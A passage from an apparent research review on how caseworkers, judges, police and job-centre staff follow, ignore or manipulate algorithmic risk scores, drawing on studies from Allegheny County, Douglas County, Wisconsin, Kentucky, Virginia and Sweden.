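- *adherence*: whether staff carry out the steps in the plan
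- *dose*: how much of the programme people receive
- *quality of delivery*: how well staff carry out the steps

For human oversight, adherence could mean that reviewers look at the file before they look at the score, as their manual requires. Dose could be the share of cases they review, and quality the share of errors they catch in those cases. If reviewers examine a proportion *r* of the system's wrong recommendations and catch a proportion *q* of the ones they examine, then

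detection rate = *r* × *q*.

An office that reviews 60 percent of the wrong recommendations and catches half of those has a detection rate of 30 percent. Its managers might then order staff to review everything. Without more staff, each review would get shorter, and *q*, the share of reviewed errors that staff catch, might fall from 50 to 30 percent. The detection rate would still be 30 percent, although the office could truthfully report that a person reviews every case.

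If fidelity to a programme's plan matters, sites that follow the plan more closely should get better results. But a well-managed clinic or welfare office may follow the plan more closely and also do better for other reasons, so the comparison can mislead. When sites that changed the plan do as well or better, the parts they changed may have been unnecessary, or the changes may have improved the programme.

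Researchers disagree about how to treat such changes. Those who favour strict fidelity point out that an evaluation tested a particular programme. If a site drops a component, it may lose the part that worked, and the evaluation becomes weak evidence about what the site is doing. Those who favour adaptation reply that sites differ in their staff, clients and services, and that people are more likely to use something they can adjust. A common compromise is to keep a programme's core components and let sites vary the rest. But it is hard to know which components are core, since an evaluation of the whole programme does not measure what each part contributed.

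Studies of technology offer some support for adaptation. Orlikowski describes users who kept temporary workarounds on machines because the workarounds were more effective than the original practice. In Snow's interviews, the chance to modify a tool was one of five conditions that appeared to affect how practitioners used it. Neither finding establishes that adapted use leads to better decisions about people.

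It matters whether anyone can see the change and compare results. If a welfare office moves its review from individual desks to a weekly meeting and records the change, an evaluator can check whether the meeting catches more errors. The Virginia officer who re-entered defendants' answers was also adapting the tool, perhaps with good judgment, but he left no record of disagreement for anyone to check.

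The theories give these predictions for AI tools. Several theories allow departures in more than one direction, so the timing of a departure and the records it leaves will often distinguish the theories better than its direction does.

| Theory | Direction of drift | Speed | Trace in records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level bureaucracy | Disuse of tools that add work, over-reliance on tools that save it | Follows changes in workload | Departures rise and fall with caseloads |
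| Discretion moves to system designers | Over-reliance | In steps, with new software or laws | Near-total agreement, little difference between officers, shifts when the software changes |
| Decoupling | Any, behind nominal oversight | Present at launch, then stable | Complete policies and training files, no data on errors caught |
| Technology in use | Any, depending on the group | As habits form, with later changes possible | Different usage logs in teams with the same tool |
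| Practical drift | Any, towards what is locally convenient | Slow, over months or years | A required step becomes rarer under an unchanged policy, recovers after an incident, then declines again |
| Implementation fidelity | Any shortfall from the plan, or an adaptation of it | Depends on training, time and support | Separate shortfalls in steps completed, cases reviewed and errors caught |

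## Interviews and observation in agencies

To find out why staff follow or ignore a tool, researchers have interviewed them and watched them work, mostly in child welfare offices and courts. Case files would look the same for two caseworkers who both followed a high risk score, even if one found it convincing and the other followed it because her manager counts overrides.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

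In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, one of the risk scores in Green's survey. When someone phones the county's hotline to report child abuse or neglect, a call screener notes the allegations, looks the family up in public records and runs the tool. The screener sees a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The tool calculates the score from hundreds of items of administrative data, including earlier reports about the family. Since 2018 it has also used the broad type of allegation, such as neglect or substance abuse, but not the details of the call.

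The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. At a score of 18 or higher, investigation is the default, and a supervisor who wants to close the report must follow an override procedure and explain why in writing. Below 18, the score is advisory. According to the county, the tool "does not replace clinical judgment".

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) studied the office under these arrangements in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. They spent about 37.5 hours there, interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors and watching most of them work. They saw seven calls that led to a recommendation made with the tool, and 14 decisions by supervisors.

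Staff often disagreed with a score because they had information that the tool lacked. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other again and again, and each report can raise the score even if the child is safe. In one case the score seemed high because the tool had counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode it. In another the score was low, but the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting, and staff sent the case for investigation. Such information may explain why, in the Allegheny evaluation that Green cites, staff overrode many of the scores that a technical glitch had made wrong.

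Management pressure discouraged staff from overriding the default. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they did so. Nobody had told the staff what rate was acceptable, but some felt they had exceeded it in certain months. One worker described going along with high scores when the allegations were minor because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Staff also found the written explanations tedious. The tool's designers had meant the form to make people reflect and to collect feedback on bad scores, but workers who used it said the replies mostly explained why the score was right.

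Most of these workers distrusted the tool, so their agreement with it was not automation bias. Some of this agreement was not over-reliance either, since the rules made investigation the default for the highest scores. The clearest departure from the tool's documented role came from a screener who had told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation, but whom they then saw switch from closing a case to investigating it after seeing a high score. The screener treated the score as an instruction, saying "I have to recommend it," although it was below the mandatory threshold and therefore only advisory.

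Workers thought they disagreed with the tool less than they once had, because they had got used to it and given up on improving it. If they were right, they were drifting towards over-reliance, and the county's records would show a rising agreement rate. A manager who saw only that rate might conclude that staff had come to trust the tool.

The county had told staff little about how the tool worked, to stop them from manipulating it. Staff experimented anyway. Some left a family member out, ran the score, then put the person back and compared the results. They also bet informally on what a score would be. They correctly worked out several factors, such as the weight of past reports, but wrongly believed that every extra person on a report raised the score, when additional children actually lowered it.

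### Scores that staff ignore or explain away

Douglas County, Colorado, introduced a similar tool without a mandatory threshold. Its Decision Aide also gave a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. Teams of caseworkers discussed each report and reached a provisional view before opening the score. They were told to consider the score in their final decision, but it did not require any particular action.

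In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of 41 of these meetings, which took place soon after the tool was introduced and covered 207 reports of maltreatment. As part of a randomised trial, only some of the teams could see the score. Unlike interviews, the transcripts record what caseworkers said to each other while they were deciding.

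When the score matched the team's view, caseworkers noted this and moved on. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. Caseworkers gave little attention to middling scores. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. A team that was undecided about a complex report opened the score, found an 8 and learned nothing from it.

But an 8 was more informative than the team thought. The screen also showed the share of children at each score whom the authorities were likely to remove from home, which was under 5 percent for every score below 9 and only 35 percent at 20. Caseworkers discussed only the score, so they seem to have read 8 as "medium" because it is near the middle of a 20-point scale. Staff in Allegheny County also disregarded scores between about 10 and 14, and complained about these "yellow reports". Simply telling staff to consider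 the score would not solve this, but an agency could display the probability more prominently or say what it expects staff to do at each level.

Caseworkers spent the most time on scores that contradicted their own judgment, usually to explain why the tool was wrong. They argued that it gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular risk factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. One team closed a report of neglect despite a score of 19, reasoning that the child had food and soap and had eventually got home from school. Some explanations relied on mistaken ideas about the tool. For example, caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use them.

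This resembles selective adherence, since the teams accepted scores that supported their views and looked for faults in the rest. Their decisions may still have been good, because the tool lacked the details of the current allegation, which caseworkers had just read. Nobody can tell whether they were right to set the tool aside without knowing what happened to the children.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, both towards more intervention. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 it reconsidered whether some cuts could have come from scratching. In the other, a score of 20 led a caseworker to alert the colleagues who were reviewing an earlier report about the same child.

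The researchers also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate reports with higher scores and found no significant association, but the estimate is imprecise. The coefficient is −0.02 per point with a standard error of 0.04, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.06. The odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could therefore be anywhere from less than a fifth of the odds at a score of 1 to about three times as high. The transcripts are better evidence that the scores had little influence.

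High scores and investigations did not go together. If the tool and the caseworkers had been judging the same thing, high-scoring cases should have been investigated more often even if nobody had looked at the scores. One possible reason for the gap is that caseworkers were asking whether the child was safe now, while the tool was predicting removal within two years. Allegheny staff described the same mismatch. One screener pointed out that the prediction was partly circular, because only the agency can remove a child and an investigation makes removal more likely.

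The two counties used similar scores, but staff in Allegheny described much more pressure to agree with them. The mandatory threshold and the monthly meetings are plausible reasons. The order of work is another, because Douglas County's teams committed to a view before they saw the score. The Douglas tool was also much newer to its users, which may also have mattered. Two counties are too few to separate these explanations.

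### Changing what goes into the tool

Staff who have to accept a tool's output can still change its inputs. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, describe this at a private agency contracted by the state of Wisconsin to provide child welfare services. Over two years, Saxena observed 80 meetings about children's cases and the researchers interviewed 20 staff members.

The state required the agency to use an algorithm built on the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment. Caseworkers rate a child on 104 items, partly from what the foster parents tell them, and repeat the assessment every six months. Its designers meant it to help professionals share information and plan a child's care. The algorithm uses the same ratings to recommend mental health services, choose one of five levels of foster care, and set how much the state pays the foster parents.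 The state, rather than frontline staff, had extended the assessment beyond its intended purpose.

Caseworkers exaggerated children's needs because foster parents receive a higher payment for a child with greater needs. They thought the basic rate was too low and feared that foster parents would give the child up, which would mean another move. Some foster parents also demanded the same payment they had received for a previous child. If the algorithm recommended a residential centre that had no places, staff changed the ratings until it recommended a placement that was available. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to do this without raising suspicion.

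One foster child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to stop working to care for the child full-time. The assessment covered only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the child's ratings before the crisis. The algorithm also cut foster parents' payments when a child improved, so those who had helped a child recover received less. Caseworkers had understandable reasons for changing the ratings, but the changes made the agency's data about the children inaccurate, and some children went to services they did not need.

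Staff in Wisconsin adjusted the recommendation to fit the decision, much as the Virginia pretrial officer did when he re-entered defendants' answers. An auditor who compared Wisconsin's recommendations with its decisions would therefore find little wrong.

The same agency had developed its own tool, 7ei, which staff liked much better. Teams score a child's situation in seven areas, such as relationships and the ability to regulate emotions, and supervisors watch for changes over time. A decline leads to a consultation rather than an automatic decision. The agency also provided continuing training, expert supervision and special meetings. Staff may have preferred 7ei for any of these reasons, or because no money depended on its scores. They may also have been reluctant to criticise their employer's own project.

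Riley interviewed 74 people, 48 of them in Virginia, visited eight jurisdictions, and found other problems with inputs in pretrial services. Some differences in scoring came from unclear rules rather than manipulation. One officer counted a defendant as employed at 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same office said the minimum was 30. The same defendant could therefore get different scores from the two officers without either of them overriding anything.

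People who never use the tool can also affect which defendants get a score. In one Virginia jurisdiction, pretrial officers suspected that jail staff were falsely reporting that defendants had declined their interviews, because arranging them was a nuisance. A defendant who isn't interviewed gets no score, and a public defender told Riley that courts could hold this against the defendant.

Riley classifies such interventions by four properties:

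- *formality*: whether rules or conventions govern the behaviour
- *traceability*: whether it leaves a record, and whether the record identifies the officer
- *observability*: who can see it, such as a judge or the public
- *enforceability*: whether it breaks an explicit rule

An official override in Virginia is formal and leaves a record. An account of aggravating circumstances also leaves a record, but it is not subject to the 15 percent limit. Changing an answer about drug use leaves no record of disagreement, and the manual's definition is loose enough that the officer may not have broken a rule.

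A stricter limit on official overrides could therefore lead staff to express disagreement in ways that are harder to see. Riley found that staff used other means where there was no formal override procedure. The head of one pretrial service took cake to the judges' meetings and arranged for her supervisors' own accounts of defendants to go into the court papers. Kentucky calculates its scores in central call centres, which makes the scores more uniform, but pretrial officers there can still influence judges through their investigative reports.

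Officers sometimes overrode the tool for reasons other than the defendant's risk. One recommended detention in rape cases whatever the tool indicated, so that the judge would be responsible for any release. "Let the judge override me," the officer said. If the judge follows that recommendation, two people have formally reviewed the case, although the officer was mainly trying to avoid blame.

### Judges who use scores as reasons

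Judges usually have more freedom than caseworkers to ignore a score. In *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, where the state had introduced a risk assessment to inform sentencing. Judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Pruss attributes this mainly to how the courts worked, not to distrust of algorithms. Counties had different customs for preparing reports before sentencing, the state's sentencing commission had altered the tool after years of opposition, and judges often did not receive information about it. If Pruss is right, a more accurate tool would not have made much difference.

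Judges in four large American criminal courts used risk scores in some cases and dismissed them in others, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024). The advisory scores estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, or 44 percent of those who handled pretrial hearings in these courts, along with 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and observed one of the courts for 50 hours. A typical hearing lasted about five minutes.

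Time pressure made the scores more attractive. One judge said they were most useful when he had just rushed into court and could not read the whole file. Another found very high and very low scores helpful but paid little attention to those in between, much like the caseworkers in Colorado. Lipsky's theory of frontline work would predict the first judge's behaviour, since the score saved him effort. Judges may therefore rely on a score most when they have the least time to check it.

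When judges had more information, they often relied on their own view of the charge over the score. One judge rejected a high score for a 62-year-old accused of possessing 0.1 grams of crack cocaine, because the score reflected a long criminal record. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man with a low score who had used a high-capacity gun magazine. The judge may have been right both times, since the tool did not consider weapons. But a judge who decides case by case whether to take the score into account can justify almost any decision.

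Judges also used scores as political cover. They worried that someone they released would commit a violent crime, but they were unlikely to be blamed for detaining someone who would have been harmless. One judge admitted citing the score to justify a release that a victim opposed. In the court that Esthappan observed, judges opened hearings by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. When they departed from it, they said they were doing so "despite" the score and gave a brief reason.

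Esthappan concludes that judges used the scores selectively to make punitive decisions look legitimate. The interviews are good evidence of selective use but weaker evidence that it led to harsher decisions, because some of the most vivid examples involve release and Esthappan did not measure outcomes. Finding out whether the scores made detention more common would require records of many decisions.

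### Police officers and the people who brief them

Predictive policing tools suggest where crime is likely so that commanders can decide where to send patrols. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), Brayne and Christin compared how a large urban police department received such tools with how a criminal court received risk scores. They found professionals in both places who feared losing their skills and being supervised more closely. Riley recounts that some police ignored the predicted "hot spots", and some tampered with the antennae on patrol cars so that managers could not listen to them. According to Esthappan's summary, judges in the court saw the scores as a way of supervising their discretion and effectively ignored them.

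Tampering with an antenna is an attempt to escape monitoring, which is different from ignoring a predicted hot spot. An officer might tamper with an antenna without objecting to the predictions. If the force responded by tracking patrols more closely, it could increase the resistance, even if the tracking also made the predictions more accurate.

For *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022), Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva spent 31 months following the introduction of a crime prediction system in the Dutch police. Intelligence officers were supposed to pass its predictions on to police managers and explain them. At first they mostly relayed the output. But they could not see how the algorithm had reached it, so they began to supply their own interpretations, and eventually they replaced its predictions with their own judgments.

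This is a clear case of drift, because the researchers stayed long enough to watch the officers' role change. It differs from ordinary disuse because a manager could follow the briefing closely and believe the force was using the algorithm, when the advice had come from a colleague. An auditor would have to compare the original output with the briefing to detect this, since comparing the briefing with the patrols would show nothing unusual.

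### What managers think their staff do

In Sweden, researchers put similar questions to staff and their managers. Since January 2012, job-centre officers had been supposed to complete a web questionnaire with every newly registered unemployed person. The tool used the answers to place the person in one of four categories according to the risk of long-term unemployment. Officers had to consider the result when deciding whether to offer help early, but they were free to decide otherwise. (The employment service has since adopted a different tool.)

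After officers described problems with the tool in an interview study, Assadi and Lundin (2014) surveyed the service more widely in *Enhetlighet och träffsäkerhet i arbetsmarknadspolitiken*. They received answers from 1,970 officers, 66 percent of a random sample, and from 325 local managers, including heads of offices and heads of sections within larger offices.

| | Officers' answers | Managers' answers |
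|---|---|---|
| Registrations in which officers use the tool | About 80% | About 70% |
| Cases in which officers ask the extra questions for people under 25 | About 20% | About 65% |
| Respondents who say that decisions match the tool in more than half of registrations | 37% | 69% of section heads, 60% of office heads |
| Respondents with a positive view of the tool | 20% | 61% of section heads, 49% of office heads |

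Managers thought staff followed the tool's recommendations much more often than staff reported. More than 80 percent of managers also considered it fairly or very important that staff follow them, although the official instructions let officers disagree. The tool's documented role was therefore less clear locally than nationally, and an officer who used this discretion might have disappointed the office head.

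The largest gap concerned the extra questions for young people, which determined whether someone under 25 could get early help at all. The questions were in a separate document, and 60 percent of officers did not know they existed. That is enough to explain why those officers did not ask them, without assuming resistance or deference. Most managers knew about the questions and apparently assumed their staff did too.

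Assadi and Lundin also gave officers the same fictional case, a motivated jobseeker in his or her forties whom the tool had placed in the third category, for which it suggested considering support. About 60 percent would have offered early help. More than 70 percent of officers gave the same answer in only about four in ten of the 151 offices with at least three replies. The service had introduced the tool partly to make decisions more uniform, but officers in the same office still disagreed about how to act on its result. The survey had no comparison group, so decisions might have varied even more without the tool.

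The staff, rather than the managers, may have been mistaken. Staff may underestimate how much a score affects them, as the Allegheny screener did. They may also exaggerate how faithfully they complete a required step. The employment service's own preliminary analysis suggested that officers used the tool in considerably fewer than the 80 percent of registrations they reported. The same person could plausibly make both errors because they want to appear both obedient and independent.

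### Limits of interviews and observation

Observation corrects some of the errors in self-report but introduces others. A caseworker in Douglas County remarked on camera that the researchers were "watching us". Eiermann and colleagues doubt that being watched changed much, because the caseworkers did not know the research questions and chatted freely about their private lives. But people who chat freely may still take more care over a decision when someone is recording it.

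The samples were also small. Kawakami and colleagues watched staff make 21 recommendations or decisions with the Allegheny tool. If staff wrongly deferred to the score in one case out of 20, the researchers would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no examples (0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34). Interviews can miss the people who use a tool most. Saxena and Guha concentrated on experienced staff, partly because most case managers leave within two years, and only two of their 20 interviewees were case managers.

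The agencies also decided whether to let the researchers in. Court administrators approved Esthappan's research and helped to recruit judges, and Douglas County recorded its own meetings. For the first part of her research, Riley approached eight places that had won grants to reduce their jail populations, and seven agreed to take part. Agencies that suspect their oversight is nominal have good reason to refuse, so these studies may understate the problem. But Allegheny's staff criticised their managers even though the agency had let the researchers in. Kawakami and colleagues left the participant codes off some sensitive quotations so that nobody at work could identify the speaker.

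None of these researchers had an independent record of which recommendations were wrong, so they could not calculate how often staff caught them. Most also visited during only one stage of a tool's use. When Allegheny's screeners said they disagreed with the tool less than before, the researchers had only the screeners' memories as evidence. Override records from the same office could confirm whether disagreement had declined.

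## Court records on judges and risk scores

Courts record their decisions in every case, so researchers can check whether judges across a whole state followed a risk score and whether they still did years later. Kentucky and Virginia are good places to look because both adopted risk scores early and statewide, with the explicit goal of reducing their jail and prison populations, according to a policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018). Judges use the scores to set bail in Kentucky and to sentence offenders in Virginia.

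### Kentucky's 2011 bail law

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and phones a judge within 24 hours. The judge then takes a few minutes to decide whether to require money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges who could not pay $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail.

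Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. The checklist it introduced in March 2011 had 12 questions. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added one. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard the risk category but not the score.

Until June 2011, officers could leave the risk level out of their call to the judge. A new law, House Bill 463, then required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk."

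The law recommended release without money bail for low and moderate risk cases, which were about 90 percent of the total, but judges had been granting it in only 32 percent. Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, instead of below 14, to match what judges were already doing. The checklist ranked defendants by risk, but the legislature set the cutoff, so a judge could accept the ranking and still think the cutoff was wrong.

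### Release rates before and after the law

Megan Stevenson's 2018 study covered more than a million Kentucky cases. In the months after the law took effect, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that "judges were going back to their prior ways," and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared.

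The effect on who was in jail was smaller still. Stevenson and Doleac report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out before trial by any route, including paying bail, rose from 63 to 67 percent, but within a couple of years was lower than before the law. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share would have risen by 37 points instead of 4. The gap between 13 points and 4 suggests that many of the people whom judges excused from paying would have paid bail anyway.

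The median judge released only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overruling the default in about two-thirds of cases. Some judges released more than 70 percent of these defendants without money bail, and others released almost none.

This before-and-after comparison assumes that release rates would have stayed on their earlier path without the law. Other changes made at the same time can distort the result, and House Bill 463, at about 150 pages, made many. Under one provision, police were to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people arrested had been accused of these minor offences, and that judges released 18 of them and 45 of the other 80, for a release rate of 63 percent. If police stopped arresting the 20, the rate would fall to 56 percent even if no judge became stricter. Unless researchers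 adjust for the change in who was arrested, they will underestimate how much more lenient judges became.

The later decline also has more than one possible explanation. Kentucky stopped using the 2011 checklist in mid-2013, so part of the change after that date could reflect a different tool, which may have sorted defendants differently. Stevenson's explanation, that judges slipped back into old habits, fits the gradual decline well. If she is right, the decline was a drift towards disuse, even though the law permitted each override.

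### When only the recommendation changed

Most agencies introduce a score and a recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which one people respond to. Kentucky used the same scoring method from March 2011 to June 2013 but added a recommendation partway through. Albright used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, with records of about 131,000 bail decisions. He excluded offences for which police were now supposed to issue citations instead of making arrests, so that the missing arrests would not distort the comparison.

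The rate of release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, for low- and moderate-risk defendants. High-risk defendants served as a comparison group because the law recommended nothing for them, and their rate showed no comparable increase. A general change in judges' attitudes to bail should have affected them too.

Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cutoff. Someone with 13 points is barely less risky than someone with 14, but only the person with 13 qualified for the recommendation. After the law, the chance of release without money bail was 12.7 percentage points higher just below the cutoff than just above it. Some of that gap had other causes, since judges heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and people just above the cutoff were more likely to have a felony conviction. But both differences already existed before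 the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40 percent over the 16 percent release rate for defendants with a score of 14.

This would be too high if some judges had never heard the risk level before the law made it compulsory. For them, the label was new as well as the recommendation. The records do not show what an officer told a judge on the phone, so Albright estimated it from the line between low and moderate risk. Defendants on both sides of that line received the same recommendation after the law and none before it, so only the label differed. The label made a difference of 9.9 points after the law and 2.0 points less before it. If judges reacted to the label in the same way whenever they heard it, they had previously been hearing it in

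(9.9 − 2.0) / 9.9 ≈ 80 percent of cases.

If the label caused all of the old 6.5-point gap at the upper cutoff, its full effect would have been 6.5 / 0.8, or about 8.1 points, and the law would have added the missing fifth, about 1.6 points. That leaves 4.6 of the 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of 29 percent. If the label caused none of the old gap, the recommendation accounts for all 6.2 points. Albright's adjusted estimate is therefore 30 to 40 percent.

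Another check was limited to people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge could see that they were low risk without a checklist. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright explains these results by the blame that judges expect. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or be arrested again, and *M* the cost to the judge's reputation if that happens. Let *d* be the chance that a defendant who has to pay will stay in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge requires money bail when

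*p* × *M* > *d* × *D*.

Judges already had the score, so the recommendation gave them no new information that would change *p*. Albright argues that it lowered *M*, because a judge who followed it could blame the legislature for a bad outcome. For example, if *p* = 0.2, *M* = 10, *d* = 0.5 and *D* = 3, the judge requires bail because *pM* (2) is greater than *dD* (1.5). If the recommendation reduces *M* to 7, *pM* falls to 1.4 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the defendant's estimated risk has not changed.

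The experiment is strong evidence that the recommendation mattered apart from the prediction, but weaker evidence about blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes or because agreeing meant they didn't have to give a reason, and either motive would produce the same pattern in the records.

Other evidence makes the explanation more plausible. Judges in Esthappan's interviews described using scores as political cover. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. An auditor who measured agreement in the month before an election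 would have seen judges follow the tool more often, though there was no clear benefit to the public.

In an earlier version of the study, Albright (2024) found that Kentucky's recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants in the low and moderate risk categories had received such release at similar rates. Most of the new gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race.

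### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing after a reform that lengthened sentences for violent crime and required people convicted of felonies to serve at least 85 percent of their terms. Legislators worried about overcrowding asked the state's sentencing commission for a tool to identify the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders, so that judges could divert them from jail or prison. Diversion usually means probation or another community sanction, but it can mean a short jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison. Virginia adopted the tool statewide in 2002 for drug, larceny and fraud cases in which the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison, and judges still made the final decision.

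*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the scores, but it detected no gains in public safety and no fall in incarceration. The evidence that judges responded comes partly from a *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. The tool recommended diversion for offenders who scored below the cutoff. Offenders on either side of it should be alike on average if their scores are close to it, so a sudden difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. An earlier working paper (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and that their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

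This design requires that nobody can move an offender across the line. The Virginia pretrial officer who re-entered answers in borderline cases was using a different tool. Doing the same with this one would have made the comparison unreliable, because the people just below the line would have included those he chose to favour. The comparison also covers only borderline cases, and judges may react differently to someone with an extremely low score.

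The cutoff comparison measures how often a recommendation changes a judge's decision, which can differ from how often judges agree with it. Suppose judges divert 40 percent of offenders just below a cutoff and 34 percent of those just above it. They agree with 40 of every 100 recommendations for diversion, but the recommendation changed only six of those outcomes, because the other 34 offenders would have been diverted without it.

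To find the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after its introduction. For nonviolent offenders, they found no change in the chance of incarceration or average sentence length, because shorter sentences for people with low scores offset longer ones for people with high scores. Reoffending should still have fallen if the scores had helped judges identify the most dangerous offenders, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

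One reason is that judges treated young defendants leniently. Age is among the best predictors of future crime, so the tool gave young defendants high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence. Even so, the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by 12 percent, relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53 percent.

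Stevenson and Doleac also considered whether prison had made high-risk offenders more likely to commit crimes later, which could have hidden a benefit of using the scores, but they found no evidence of this. Weak predictions are a more likely contributor to the lack of an observed benefit. Even a model the researchers built themselves explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending, though it could still separate many higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

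Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the recommended sentence, by extending the upper end of the guideline range for people with high scores. Those just above the cutoff received sentences 34 percent longer than those just below it, but average sentences for sex offenders fell after the state introduced the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically. Many of the judges they interviewed feared blame for a release that went wrong, as did the judges Esthappan interviewed, and a low score gave them a second opinion to cite. The tool may also have convinced judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, and the sentencing data cannot rule this out.

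### Why Virginia judges passed over low scores

In 2016, the tool rated 46 percent of eligible offenders low risk, but judges diverted only 42 percent of those to an alternative sentence. Leniency towards the young does not explain why they diverted so few. As in Kentucky, the judges differed widely. The strictest diverted about 20 percent of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70 percent, according to Stevenson and Doleac.

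A survey of Virginia's judges offers some reasons. A strong majority agreed in principle that a sentence should take account of the risk of reoffending, but a sizeable minority were very uncomfortable with using risk in sentencing. One judge admitted to paying little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." A strong majority said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. Judges had received almost no training on the scores, and some did not fully realise that the scores were available.

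A shortage of treatment programmes only partly explains why judges ignore recommendations for diversion. A judge may have little choice if the court has no programme to send people to, and places with more behavioural health services tended to use alternative sentences more. But diversion rates were low even in many of Virginia's most populous counties, where one would expect more services.

### Whether disuse is a failure

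Both legislatures wanted fewer low-risk people behind bars, and judges largely prevented that. In Kentucky, judges were often resisting a policy choice rather than a prediction, since the legislature had already decided how much risk the state should accept. The differences between judges are another reason to call this a failure. Caseloads vary, but probably not enough to justify one judge releasing most low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail and another releasing almost none. A decision affected by the judge's next election would have even less to do with the defendant.

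The contrary view is that lawmakers left the decision to judges because a risk score omits things a sentence should reflect, such as how blameworthy someone is. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may accept the prediction and still think prison would be unjust. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strict adherence to the scores would have reduced incarceration in Virginia but lengthened sentences for young people. A judge also has good reason not to let a score decide a case when the tool predicts as weakly as Virginia's.

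This defence is more convincing for sentencing than for bail. Bail is legally meant to ensure that defendants return to court and that the public is safe, so a Kentucky judge could not properly require money as punishment. The judge would need a reason to think the score had understated the risk, such as a recent threat to a witness. Some overrides surely had such a reason, but it is hard to believe that the median judge had one for about two-thirds of low- and moderate-risk defendants.

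More training would help a judge who has never heard of the scores, but it would do little for one who fears losing an election. Stevenson and Doleac point to New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after the state introduced risk scores. The governor there appoints the judges, and two successive governors supported the reform. But New Jersey also overhauled its bail system at the same time, so it is unclear whether appointing judges explains the drop.

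### What court records leave out

Evaluating an individual override requires knowing what the judge had heard and why it mattered, but a Kentucky judge could explain an override in two words, and nobody recorded the rest of the call. Agreement with the recommendation is even harder to interpret. Before the 2011 law, when judges had no recommendation to follow, they released 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised that share by about 15 points, to roughly 46 percent. About two-thirds of the decisions that matched the recommendation would therefore have matched it anyway, and the records do not show which ones.

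Court records also do not show whether a judge read the score. Albright could estimate that judges had heard the risk level in about 80 percent of earlier cases, but could not identify any of the specific calls in which it came up. The Virginia judge who mentioned psychics must sometimes have imposed the sentence that the worksheet recommended. In the court's data, those cases look the same as cases in which a colleague studied the worksheet and imposed the recommended sentence.

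## Override records in welfare offices and police stations

Researchers can seldom tell from override records which recommendations were wrong, but a software fault in Allegheny County caused errors in some risk scores that they could check later.

### The Allegheny glitch

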